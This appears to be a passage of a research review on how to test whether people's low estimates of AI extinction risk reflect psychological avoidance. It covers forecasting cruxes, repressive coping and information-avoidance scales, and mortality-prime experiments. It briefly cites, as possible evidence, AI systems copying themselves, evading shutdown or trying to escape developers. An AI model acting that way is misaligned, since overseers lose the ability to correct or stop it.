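Observations that a skeptic has already agreed would matter are a better test of avoidance than arguments, which the skeptic may have good reasons to reject. The researcher asks what would raise the estimate and by how much, waits for it to happen, and then asks for the estimate again. Confident respondents should raise their estimates by roughly the amount they said they would. Avoidant respondents may have agreed to a condition because it seemed remote, and should be tempted to explain it away when it happens.

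The answers given in advance have to be consistent with one another. If C is the condition, then

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + P(not C) × P(catastrophe if not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic whose overall risk estimate is 1%. The skeptic thinks the condition has a 20% chance of occurring, and would put the risk at 3.37% if it did and 0.41% if it didn't. If the condition occurs and the skeptic still says 1%, that is lower than the 3.37% they said they would give, whatever anyone else thinks the true risk is.

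The formula also limits how much movement a researcher can expect. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Most of the time, a consistent skeptic's estimate will hardly move, so a fair test needs either many people or many conditions.

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best conditions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their estimates. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic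 and a typical concerned participant.

A condition has to be one the person accepts as relevant. In an example that accompanies the Forecasting Research Institute's data, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk at 3% and would still say 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people. If such an attack occurred and Eve kept the same estimate, she would be consistent with what she had said before, but a commentator who saw only the attack and the unchanged number might well call it denial.

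The same caution applies to surprising progress in AI. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected one to do so in 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, with similar accuracy overall. Whether the eleven skeptics should therefore have raised their estimates depends on their reasons. One of them had argued that human-level AI would take longer than experts thought. Faster progress weakens that argument, but it weakens the argument that killing everyone is hard much less. The participants also didn't generally regard progress in AI abilities as a strong crux, so they hadn't committed to changing their estimates because of it.

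The skeptics' main cruxes included demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, so reports of AI agents behaving dangerously could be what they had in mind. These reports, too, have to be checked against the condition as the skeptics understood it in 2023. A later survey of the same people could begin before 2030, because a condition can be met at any time. Before asking for new estimates, the researchers would have to record which conditions had been met. Otherwise they could choose the incidents that made the skeptics look most stubborn.

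People can honestly disagree about whether a condition has been met. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report found parts of the METR question confusing and thought that one requirement would be much harder for an advanced AI to meet than the others. An avoidant respondent could use this ambiguity to avoid admitting that a condition has been met. A researcher could limit this problem by describing several imaginary incidents at the start and asking which would meet the condition.

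A skeptic may also have good reasons for not raising their estimate as far as they promised. The condition might be met in a technical, harmless way, or new laws might reduce the risk at the same time. The original promise might also have been careless. The institute recommended spending only about ten minutes on each of its 33 quick forecasts, although it asked for about an hour on the most promising questions. Errors like these should average out over many conditions, unless the person consistently moves too little after alarming news. The researcher should therefore also ask about reassuring conditions. Someone who lowers their estimate as promised after good news, but repeatedly fails to raise it as promised after bad news, shows the pattern we would expect from avoidance.

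Both groups in the collaboration said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds about AI risk. This condition is less useful for telling avoidance apart from confident low expectations, because a person could satisfy it by following the group without ever thinking about the danger. It may still be sensible, since respected colleagues usually have reasons for changing their minds.

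### Engaging because you expect to win

Willingness to engage with the other side, which has so far counted as evidence of a confident low expectation, should be interpreted with care. In *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, Albarracín and Mitchell (2004) studied "defensive confidence", a person's belief that they can successfully defend their opinions against attack. People with a lot of it may read opposing arguments because they expect to beat them.

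In one experiment, 40 students said how much they would like to read texts for and against abortion and euthanasia. Preferences correlated closely with existing opinions among students low in defensive confidence (0.80 for abortion and 0.85 for euthanasia), but much less among those high in it (0.35 and 0.28). The researchers also produced this difference temporarily in an experiment with 75 students, by having some write about a time they had felt sure they were right and others about a time they had felt doubtful. Those who wrote about doubt more strongly preferred texts that matched their opinions.

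In a further study, 193 students read the text they had chosen. Their opinions about abortion before and after reading correlated at 0.70 among students low in defensive confidence and 0.37 among those high in it, so the confident students' opinions changed more. This seems to have happened because more of them read the opposing text, although the test of that explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. When Albarracín and Mitchell accounted for which text students had read, they found that an opposing text swayed the less confident students more than the confident ones.

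In the adversarial collaboration, the institute had selected the skeptics partly for their skill at explaining their forecasts, so they probably had plenty of defensive confidence. They also couldn't choose which arguments to read, so the study resembled the comparison in which confident people resist persuasion more. The skeptics may have changed their estimates only slightly because they had better arguments, or because they were practiced at defending a position. Their willingness to take part doesn't help us choose between these explanations.

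The results also suggest that someone who refuses to debate AI risk may not be afraid of AI. Defensive confidence was closely related to confidence in public speaking and to a habit of forming opinions. It was unrelated to a scale that measures whether people tend to avoid or approach threatening material. A shy person with a considered estimate could turn down a debate and look avoidant. Offering something to read in private would be a fairer test, and a few questions about defensive confidence would help researchers interpret the choice.

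A later randomized trial in Germany, *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, found something similar with a simpler measure, people's confidence in their existing opinion. People with low confidence were more likely to choose blog posts that agreed with their views on antidepressants and psychotherapy. All of this research concerns opinions rather than probabilities, and a student can change their mind about abortion without having to accept that they might be in danger.

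### Defense or reasonable doubt

Someone who rejects an alarming report may think it is weak evidence, though an observer who believes the report will suspect defensiveness. Two people can both reason correctly and still respond differently to the same report because they hold different beliefs about journalists. Suppose both put the risk at 1% and read that an AI tried to escape from its developers. The first thinks such a story is nine times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, and so should raise the estimate to about 8%. The second thinks journalists would publish stories like this in either case and that the danger makes them only one and a half times as likely, and so should raise the estimate to 1.5%.

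Fear could be part of why the second person distrusts the source. A researcher can investigate this by showing people reports of the same quality with opposite conclusions. A consistent skeptic who dismisses a worrying study because it is small should also dismiss a reassuring study of the same size. However, a person who already has good evidence that the risk is low can reasonably look harder for mistakes in a study that contradicts it, so a moderate difference in treatment is weak evidence of fear.

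People may also resist correction because they haven't heard an answer to their own objection. Many researchers have attributed conspiracy beliefs to a wish to believe, partly because such beliefs seemed to survive all correction. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which people's belief fell substantially and durably after they talked to an AI that answered their particular reasons with evidence. They may still have had motives for believing, but their earlier resistance to general corrections was poor evidence that facts couldn't change their minds.

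Field's experiment with AI experts shows how little a general text can reveal. Each expert read one of four pieces, including a vivid warning by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance, and reactions to the different texts were similar. Field suggests that the experts may have been defensive. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the reading, which took less than five minutes, may have been too short for experts to learn anything new.

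### Unfamiliar or unpersuaded

Lack of change is easier to interpret when the researcher knows what people had already heard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts who knew less about AI safety were also less concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. If so, many experts give low estimates because they lack information rather than because they are avoiding the subject.

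The relationship was weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. AI safety researchers may account for part of this correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, knew the terms well, and were far more concerned than anyone else. They presumably chose their field because they were already worried, so their concern would have come before their familiarity with the terms.

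People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. A better test would describe the argument in ordinary words and ask whether people had heard it before.

The audience at the Harvard talk is a useful comparison because familiarity was not significantly related to estimates before the event. Kestin and Soares found a relationship only afterward, once the newcomers had raised their estimates. Most attendees did not change their answers. Of the 89, 54 gave the same estimate before and after, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Attendees' initial estimates did not significantly predict whether they would change them.

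After a talk of about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including the suggestion that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier systems would have. Kestin and Soares suggest that these objections may be why two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, though it could also have been chance. The other eight didn't change their answers, but this doesn't show whether they already knew the arguments or were avoiding them.

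The wording of the survey would also have hidden some of the most interesting changes. A skeptic who moved from 0.1% to 4% would have stayed in the "under 5%" category. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so anyone whose low estimate depended on governments stepping in had to set that reason aside before answering. Respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour with a specialist may have made some of them feel less expert than when they arrived.

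### Fluent reasons

Articulate people can produce good reasons for almost anything, including beliefs they hold for comfort. A lawyer or a philosopher could score all four points for an explanation invented while typing. Asking for the opposing case doesn't solve this, since lawyers practice that too. A high score is therefore better evidence that someone knows the subject than that their reasons produced the estimate.

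A researcher can test whether a reason supports an estimate by taking the reason away and seeing whether the estimate changes. This works well for the skeptics' favorite argument, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Suppose someone says that extinction would require five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance if the earlier ones have happened, which gives about 0.1%. The researcher then asks the person to assume that one of the five is certain, for example that AI systems will definitely seek power. The estimate should rise fourfold, to about 0.4%. If it stays at 0.1%, the number probably didn't come from the five steps.

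The test is harder to pass by quick thinking if the researcher asks for the five probabilities again some weeks later, without showing the earlier answers. Someone who worked them out carefully should give similar figures, while someone who made them up to reach 0.1% may give different ones that multiply to the same total. Different figures would still not show that fear was responsible, because many calm people settle on a number first and find the steps later, and some good forecasters start from how often comparable disasters have happened and never use steps. The researcher should ask how people reached their estimate before choosing which part of it to test.

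## Anxiety, defensiveness and avoidance scales

A researcher could test whether fear lowers some people's estimates of the risk from AI by giving survey respondents an anxiety questionnaire and checking whether anxious people give lower estimates than calm people. But people who have got rid of a fear, or won't admit to it, will look as calm on the questionnaire as people who never had it.

A correlation between anxiety and risk estimates can't show whether some people give low estimates because they are avoiding the subject. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents report high anxiety and put the chance of extinction at 20%, while the other 60 report low anxiety and put it at 0.5%. The perfect correlation would seem to suggest that fear raises estimates if it has any effect, but the researcher would get the same result whether none of the 60 were avoiding the subject or half of them were.

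Asking about anxiety over AI in particular creates another problem, because people who think AI is safe have no reason to fear it. Their calm may result from their low estimate, however they arrived at it. A questionnaire about general anxiety avoids this, but people who are nervous about exams or money aren't necessarily nervous about AI. General anxiety also did not significantly predict wishful thinking in the pattern experiments.

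### Calm people and repressors

Psychologists who study stress had a similar difficulty, because people's reports of how anxious they tended to be often did not match their behavior and bodily reactions. To address this, *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles* (Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson, 1979) combined the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale with a measure of defensiveness, the Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale. The Marlowe-Crowne scale asks people whether they have virtues that hardly anyone can honestly claim, such as never having intensely disliked anyone. Someone who claims many of them is probably reluctant to admit to faults, and may be just as reluctant to admit to fear.

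The team studied 40 male college students in three groups. The "truly low-anxious" men scored low on both the anxiety and defensiveness questionnaires, the repressors had low anxiety but high defensiveness, and the third group had moderately high anxiety. While the students did a phrase association task, the researchers recorded their heart rate, skin resistance and forehead muscle tension. They also measured how long the students took to respond, how much they avoided the content of the phrases, and how disrupted their speech was. On all six measures, the repressors seemed more stressed than the truly low-anxious men, although they had reported less anxiety. The anxious group seemed to fall in between.

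A researcher would hope to find this kind of difference between avoidant and confident respondents, who may look equally calm in a survey. If the method carried over to AI, a low estimate from a repressor would be more suspicious than one from a truly low-anxious person. However, the study had only 40 participants in three groups, all young men, and it measured stress during a laboratory task rather than beliefs about the future.

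Health research links repressors to low risk estimates more directly. Repressors tend to be more optimistic than other people about their own health, and differences in self-esteem don't fully explain this. Their optimism is comparative, meaning they think they are less likely than others to become ill, and it appears mainly for problems people believe they can control.

Some of that optimism may be justified. In a review of three decades of research, Myers mentions preliminary findings that repressors may look after themselves better than other people do when they see a health behavior as under their control. Someone who exercises and doesn't smoke is right to expect a lower risk of heart disease than average.

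Extinction from AI differs from these illnesses in both respects, because nobody would be exempt and hardly anyone thinks they can prevent it alone. Myers also describes repressors as avoiding negative information about themselves. A forecast about humanity may not threaten their self-image unless they work in AI and would have to accept that their research is dangerous. The method therefore seems more promising for AI researchers than for the public, though it would need testing on both.

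### What the defensiveness scale adds

Researchers adopted the method widely, usually adding a fourth group for people who score high on both questionnaires. Furnham, Petrides and colleagues (2003), in *Repressive coping style and positive self-presentation*, reviewed 59 studies and found a fairly consistent pattern. Repressors nearly always appeared healthier and better adjusted than everyone else on questionnaires, but seemed highly sensitive to threatening information, especially personal information, when studies measured attention, memory or bodily reactions.

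Furnham and colleagues then gave 259 people, mostly undergraduates, a set of questionnaires that included a measure of optimism. They divided people into high and low scorers at the average score on each scale.

| Group | Reported anxiety | Defensiveness | People | Average optimism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly low-anxious | Low | Low | 59 | 47 |
| Repressors | Low | High | 76 | 49 |
| Non-defensive, high-anxious | High | Low | 69 | 42 |
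| Defensive, high-anxious | High | High | 55 | 44 |

Repressors (defensive people with low anxiety) were the most optimistic, as the theory of repression predicts. A simpler explanation is that defensiveness and low anxiety each raised optimism separately, with no extra effect from combining them. Defensive people scored two points higher than non-defensive people whether their anxiety was low (49 against 47) or high (44 against 42). Low anxiety added five points whether people were defensive or not.

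Statisticians call a special effect of a combination an interaction. If A is anxiety and D is defensiveness, a researcher can predict some other trait, Y, with

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂D + b₃(A × D)

If b₃ is zero, the effects of anxiety and defensiveness add together. Furnham and colleagues fitted this equation to five traits, including impulsiveness and people's estimates of their own intelligence, and b₃ was never close to significant. They concluded that anxiety or defensiveness alone could explain many of the findings about repressors, and that anxiety usually mattered more.

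For a survey about AI, it doesn't much matter whether the effects of anxiety and defensiveness add up or interact. The researcher wants to know whether defensive people who report low anxiety give lower risk estimates than other people who report low anxiety, and a simple effect of defensiveness could also produce that difference. More worryingly, repressors differed significantly from the truly low-anxious group in only one of 16 comparisons, in which they described themselves as less prone to harmful impulsiveness. Risk estimates are also questionnaire answers, so the two groups may give similar estimates even if their heart rates differ.

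Furnham and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion. Most of their questionnaires covered attractive qualities, while repression is supposed to concern unpleasant ones. They also had no objective measures to compare with participants' self-descriptions. In addition, they cite several experiments in which defensiveness had an effect and anxiety did not.

Repressors are also too common for the label to be strong evidence of avoidance. They made up 29% of the sample in the table and 56% of the people with low anxiety. Myers estimates that they make up as much as half of certain populations. Suppose that 50% of avoidant low estimators are repressors, compared with 30% of other low estimators. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.7, so learning that someone is a repressor would raise a researcher's estimate of the chance that they are avoidant from 20% to only 29%. Because the cutoffs were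 the sample averages, the same person could also be classified as a repressor in one survey and as truly low-anxious in another.

### Looking good or feeling safe

The Marlowe-Crowne scale was designed to measure social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Weinberger later argued that repressors mainly want to convince themselves, rather than just other people, that they aren't prone to negative feelings. The scale can't distinguish between these motives. Furnham and colleagues think it very likely that a sizable share of the people it identifies as repressors are simply lying to look better.

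In a survey about AI, someone who lied by giving a low estimate would be insincere rather than avoidant. To check for this, researchers could promise complete anonymity to a random half of the sample. If defensive respondents gave higher estimates when promised anonymity than defensive respondents without that promise, at least some of the difference between defensive and other respondents would be due to the impression the defensive ones wanted to make.

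Which estimate makes a good impression also depends on the audience. A defensive person who works at an AI company might think a low estimate sounds sensible, while one whose friends campaign for AI safety might think it sounds naive. Most US adults in the Public First poll rated the risk as at least moderate, and the wish to fit in could raise estimates among people who know this. A researcher might therefore find no overall relation between defensiveness and estimates even if some repressors were avoiding the subject.

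Researchers can also ask about avoidance directly instead of inferring it from claims of perfect manners. *Coping With Anxiety* describes a model by the psychologist Heinz Walter Krohne that treats cognitive avoidance and vigilance as separate tendencies. Cognitive avoidance means turning attention away from signs of a threat, and vigilance means searching for them so as not to be surprised. A confident skeptic should have ordinary scores on both. Someone who gives a low estimate and scores high on avoidance and low on vigilance would be a better candidate for an avoidance-driven estimate than a repressor, though a general habit of ignoring threats may not extend to AI.

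### Measuring the body's reaction

Physiological measures are attractive because most people can't control them as easily as their answers. According to *Expensive Egos*, many studies have linked defensive or repressive coping to stronger cardiovascular reactions under stress, even though defensive people tend to say they are less stressed and more competent than others. It also notes that one study found the opposite and that nearly all the participants have been men. One study that included women found the same pattern in both sexes.

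People's bodily reactions to a description of AI killing everyone measure how unpleasant it is to hear, not how probable they think it is. Suppose a researcher attaches sensors to people who put the risk of extinction below 1% and plays them such a description. Some report feeling calm while their hearts race. This mismatch could be a sign of repression, but a confident skeptic's heart might race too. A vivid account of children dying is upsetting however unlikely it is, and people sweat during horror films without believing that the monster exists.

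Adding a second, equally vivid description of humanity dying in an asteroid strike would remove the effect of gruesome detail. A skeptic should react about as strongly to both descriptions, while someone who is secretly afraid of AI should react more strongly to the AI version. But a person might still react more to AI because the story is new to them or because AI is part of their working life. The measurements would also need a laboratory, which rules out samples of several thousand people.

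Response times are much easier to collect, since an online survey can record them automatically. Reaction time was one of the behavioral measures that distinguished repressors in the 1979 study. On a question about extinction, however, people may answer slowly because they are struggling with an unwelcome thought or because they are working out a probability, and they may answer quickly because they want to escape the subject or because they settled the matter years ago.

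### Questionnaires about avoiding information

Information avoidance is easier to ask about than repression. The psychologists Howell and Shepperd developed the Information Avoidance Scale, which has eight statements with a blank for the topic. In *The impact of magnetic resonance imaging anxiety on treatment adherence*, for example, patients rated statements such as "I would rather not know the results of the MRI examination". A version about AI could begin with "I would rather not know how dangerous AI is."

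People answer the statements fairly consistently. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one item also agree with the others. It was 0.90 for the seven items about COVID-19 in *Double burden of COVID-19 knowledge deficit* and 0.71 for six items about personal health in *Dyadic concordance and associations of beliefs with intentions to learn carrier results*. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but not that they measure fear.

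Boredom could produce the same answers. Four of the eight statements on the scale say that the person wants to know the information or that knowing it is important, and disagreeing with them counts as avoidance. A skeptic who thinks there is little to learn about AI catastrophe would disagree with all four and could score fairly high. Siebenhaar, Köther and Alpers (2020), in *COVID-19 Information Avoidance Scale*, added a statement closer to the motive: "I feel better, when I learn less new information about COVID-19." A bored person has little reason to agree with that, although someone who finds the news coverage irritating might.

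In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) described specific situations instead of using general statements, because they suspected that people dislike thinking of themselves as avoiders but easily find excuses for avoiding particular news. One of their 13 items describes a genetic test that can show, at no extra cost, whether someone has an elevated risk of Alzheimer's disease. Another offers an estimate of life expectancy based on a medical checkup. In their first study, with 380 people, about 32% of answers were that the person "definitely" or "probably" didn't want to know. In a second sample, scores four weeks apart correlated at 0.64, so the tendency is fairly stable but far from fixed.

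The team then tested whether the scale predicted behavior by offering 1,430 participants a link to a website with possibly unwelcome information, on topics that included the risk of burnout, the gender pay gap and the local effects of climate change. Each additional point on the four-point scale multiplied the odds of accepting the link by 1.83. Howell and Shepperd's scale, which the same people completed for health, finances and how others see them, did not significantly predict the choice (odds ratio 0.94).

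Even the better scale would classify individuals poorly. A full point is about twice the standard deviation, which is a large difference between two people. If 50% of people with an average score accept the link, the odds ratio implies that about 57% of people one standard deviation higher would accept it. Scores also did not predict whether people would look at a retirement calculator, even though the scale includes several questions about money.

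A scenario about AI could deal with the boredom problem by making the information perfect: "A completely reliable computer can tell you the chance that AI will cause human extinction in your lifetime. Do you want to know?" People who sincerely put the risk below 1% should expect good news, so a firm refusal would be surprising. It still wouldn't prove avoidance, because even a small chance of terrible news might put a calm person off. *Predictors of Information Avoidance* reports two studies, one on romantic relationships and one on physical attractiveness, in which people who avoided information and people who sought it did not differ in what they expected it to say.

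### Do people who see less risk avoid more?

If avoidance lowers estimates, people with high avoidance scores should tend to give low estimates. Health researchers have tested this several times, with conflicting results.

Orom, Schofield and colleagues (2021), in *Agency beliefs are associated with lower health information avoidance*, found no relationship between avoiding health information and people's estimates of their risk, either absolute or relative to others, in two representative samples of US adults. Avoidance was common, with about a third of people preferring not to learn about diabetes and a fifth preferring not to learn about colorectal cancer. People who worried about getting the disease avoided information less than those who didn't.

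In the COVID-19 study, people who saw less risk and worried less avoided more, which seems to support the avoidance explanation. Among its 561 students, avoidance fell by 0.88 points, on a scale from 7 to 35, for each step up a five-point scale of perceived risk. When the researchers adjusted for worry, health literacy and demographic differences, this drop shrank to between 0.33 and 0.39 points and was no longer significant. Avoidance still fell by around one point for each step up in worry.

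But students who felt safe may have thought there was nothing worth learning. Ignorance could also explain the pattern, since people who don't follow the news may never learn how large a risk is. Both explanations seem to account for the results on worry better than avoidance does, because frightened people should have the most to gain from looking away. But repressors wouldn't report their worry, so the results can't rule out avoidance.

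A third study, *Exploring the roles of fear and powerlessness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found the reverse among 557 COVID-19 patients surveyed in temporary hospitals in Shanghai. Patients who saw more risk avoided more information (a correlation of 0.28). Fear was almost unrelated to avoidance (0.05), while feeling powerless was related to it (0.26). The patients were already infected, so information could no longer help them avoid catching the disease. The risk scale also included statements such as not knowing what causes COVID-19. People who had ignored the news would tend to agree with these, which would produce a correlation between risk scores and avoidance even if neither perceived risk nor avoidance affected the other.

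Someone who thinks denial lowers risk estimates could explain all three results. They could say that people are protecting a comfortable belief if low estimates go with avoidance, that people are too frightened to look if high estimates go with avoidance, and that the two effects cancel out if there is no relationship. An explanation that fits every possible result isn't supported by any of them, so a researcher needs a prediction that could fail.

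One such prediction is that avoidant people will avoid bad news more than good news, while bored people will ignore both. In early versions of their scale, Ho and colleagues found that people were generally less interested in information when they expected it to be bad. In an AI survey, researchers could take the respondents who gave low risk estimates and offer a random half of them a short report titled "AI is more dangerous than experts thought" and the other half one titled "AI is less dangerous than experts thought". If 30% accepted the reassuring report and 15% the alarming one, boredom alone couldn't explain the gap. But some skeptics might turn down the alarming report because they expected it to be wrong, so the gap would probably overstate the amount of avoidance.

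Feelings of powerlessness deserve a separate question. The patients in Shanghai avoided more when they felt powerless, and Orom and colleagues found more avoidance among people who thought they had little control over their health. Most citizens have even less control over AI than over their own health. Someone may reasonably decide not to read about a danger they can do nothing about, whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 40%.

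### Personality and fear of AI

Research on AI has so far mostly examined how personality relates to attitudes and worries rather than probability estimates. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that more favorable views of AI's large-scale impact were associated with lower neuroticism (a tendency to experience unpleasant emotions), less loneliness, and greater agreeableness, social confidence and familiarity with technology. The sample was 402 US residents recruited online in June 2023, half of whom had just chatted with a chatbot for at least ten minutes (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most participants disagreed with statements about doom.

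The study doesn't rule out the idea that fear lowers estimates, even though its more anxious participants were more pessimistic. Repressors score low on anxiety and tend to describe themselves in flattering terms, so they would probably have been among the calm, sociable optimists. The study had no defensiveness scale to separate them from people who were truly relaxed.

Another difficulty is that its "p(doom)" statements didn't measure probability estimates. One was "I worry that AI will take over the world". A nervous person who puts the chance at 1% may agree, while a calm person who puts it at 10% may disagree. Neurotic people also seem to worry more about mundane uses of AI. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, Chinese medical students who scored higher on neuroticism were more concerned about data privacy and security. The relationship between neuroticism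 and "doom" may therefore reflect a general tendency to worry and have little to do with how likely people think doom is.

Worries about AI also tend to occur together. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 US adults in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 issues, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. A single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict overall concern, and 12 characteristics, including age, politics, income and religiosity, together explained only 8% of the variation in it. A researcher looking for avoidance could check whether someone is much less concerned about superintelligence than about the other 15 issues. That would rule out people who are unconcerned about AI in general, but not a confident skeptic who worries about fake videos and thinks superintelligence is centuries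 away.

Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, separately measured 159 Americans' fear of the singularity and their expectations about its consequences. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. People who feared it more also expected worse consequences, such as greater loneliness, with a correlation of 0.51. This suggests that fear and pessimism usually go together, but expecting bad consequences is also a good reason to be afraid. As in the example of the 100 respondents, the correlation would be much the same if some of those reporting little fear had pushed it out of mind.

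Links between personality and attitudes may not hold everywhere. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference for authority and tradition went with more negative attitudes among Serbian men but more positive ones among Serbian women. A second study found different predictors in Germany and Serbia. A personality profile of the "avoidant skeptic" based on one country could easily be wrong in another.

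*Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era* (Zhou, 2026) addresses defense against AI anxiety most directly. The project, presented as a poster at a psychology convention in Barcelona in May 2026, uses questionnaires and interviews to compare people with high and low anxiety. Zhou hypothesizes that people with more existential anxiety rely more on defenses such as repression, denial and displacement (redirecting a feeling toward something safer). The abstract reports no results.

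The comparison may be hard to interpret if it relies on self-reported anxiety. Someone whose repression works well should report little anxiety, and would be placed in the group that Zhou expects to repress less. The hypothesis could then fail even if the most repressive people in the sample were terrified of AI but didn't report it. Interviews might identify some of these people, particularly if the interviewer challenges contradictions, as in the research on defensive speech.

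### Explaining away high estimates

Anyone who wants to dismiss high estimates can use the same correlations. Suppose neurotic people put the risk at 20% on average and calm people put it at 5%. A worried person could say that the calm group is in denial, and a skeptic could say that the neurotic group sees disaster everywhere. The correlation fits both accounts equally well, and we can't tell which group is further off because nobody knows the true probability.

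Skeptics could similarly argue that high estimates of AI risk come from an old religious fear of the end of the world, now applied to AI. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see global risks such as AI, climate change and pandemics as more severe and fear them more. Billet was also lead author of a study that found such beliefs surprisingly common in the United States, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*. Religious fear may explain some people's high estimates, but others may expect the world to end soon because they have read about AI and found the arguments convincing.

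People with high estimates can also avoid information. Someone who has left a career to campaign against AI might skip reassuring articles because it would be painful to learn that the danger is small. If researchers give these questionnaires only to people with low estimates, they will find psychological explanations only for low estimates. If 30% of the people who answer "under 1%" are repressors, but so are 30% of the people who answer "over 20%", the first figure is not evidence that low estimates come from denial.

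## Mortality primes, stronger threats and reassurance

Experiments can give better evidence than correlations about whether fear changes people's risk estimates. The researcher makes a danger more or less painful to think about, without giving people new information about how likely it is, and checks whether their estimates change.

### Changing the pressure but not the evidence

A stronger threat should lower an avoidant person's estimate, because there is more distress to escape, and reassurance should raise it. A confident person's estimate should stay put in both cases, since the evidence behind it hasn't changed. An uninformed person has no reason to move either, unless the materials happen to teach them something. (Payment for accuracy also changes the pressure, by making a comfortable mistake expensive, but it did little in the pattern experiments.)

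Reassurance is a better test for avoidance than threat. If a frightening exercise lowers a group's average estimate from 5% to 3%, fear can evidently push estimates down, but the original 5% may have involved no avoidance. If a calming exercise raises the average from 3% to 5%, distress was probably already holding the estimates down, which is what makes an estimate avoidance-driven. Reassurance can also move estimates near zero further than threat can, because they can't fall much.

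Either test needs a randomly chosen comparison group. People who give an extremely low number in one survey tend to give a somewhat higher one in the next, because some of them ticked the lowest box carelessly the first time. A researcher who reassured every participant could mistake this rise for a sign that avoidance had ended.

Comparing randomly assigned groups shows the average shift, but not which people are avoidant. Suppose 200 people estimated a risk at 0.5% last month, and a random half now do a calming exercise. Afterward, the calmed group averages 1.5% and the comparison group 0.7%. The exercise may have raised 20 people's estimates by four percentage points and left the other 80 unchanged, or it may have raised all 100 by 0.8 points. The spread of the answers could help distinguish these possibilities, but nobody can know what any one person would have said without the exercise.

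A researcher can offer only a probability about any individual. Suppose 25% of the calmed group raised their estimates by at least three points, compared with 5% of the comparison group. If the exercise stopped nobody from raising their estimate, it accounts for 20 of every 25 such rises in the calmed group, so each person who made one has about an 80% chance of having done so because of the exercise. The researcher can't classify the other 75% of the group, because the exercise may have failed to calm them.

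Effects will be hard to detect if few people are avoidant. If a fifth of the sample is avoidant and an exercise moves their answers by 0.3 standard deviations, the overall average moves by only 0.06. A researcher would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

### Writing about one's own death

Mortality primes usually consist of two writing tasks. In Rife, Lambert and colleagues' *Registered Replication Report* (2025), participants described "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you", and then what they thought would happen to them as they died and once they were dead. A comparison group answered the same questions about dental pain, which is also unpleasant but rarely life-threatening. Neither set of questions contains any information about AI, so a mortality prime could increase the pressure on a risk estimate without changing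 the evidence.

Terror management theory predicts that people's reactions to a reminder of death change over time. According to *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), people who are consciously thinking about death suppress the thought, or deny that they are vulnerable so that death seems far off. Once the thought has left their attention but is still close to mind, they instead defend their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* adds that the denial appears shortly after the reminder, while the defense of self-esteem and culture usually follows a delay and a distraction. *Can death be good for your health?*, an article from the existential psychology society ISSEP, credits the finding on denial to a 2000 study by Greenberg and colleagues.

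If the theory is right, avoidant respondents should give lower estimates of AI risk when the question comes straight after the writing. But the theory also allows for people to take a danger seriously and act on it. ISSEP notes that someone who is consciously thinking about death may cut down on salt, stop smoking or start going to the gym. Most people have no equivalent step to take against AI, which might make denial more likely, though this is a guess.

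Rife and colleagues tested whether the prime makes people think about death. Their 22 labs in 11 countries collected usable data from 3,447 students. In one task, students filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could be death-related. For example, "COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". Students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain. Among those who had written about death, students who did the task immediately produced 0.2 more such words than students who first read an article about a renovated hotel.

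The prime therefore seems to work best without a delay, which suits a test of immediate denial. But Rife and colleagues take the same result as evidence against the idea that people at first suppress thoughts of death, and they question whether such a small increase could change anyone's beliefs. They began collecting data in spring 2020, when people in the comparison group may also have been thinking about death.

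### The replication record

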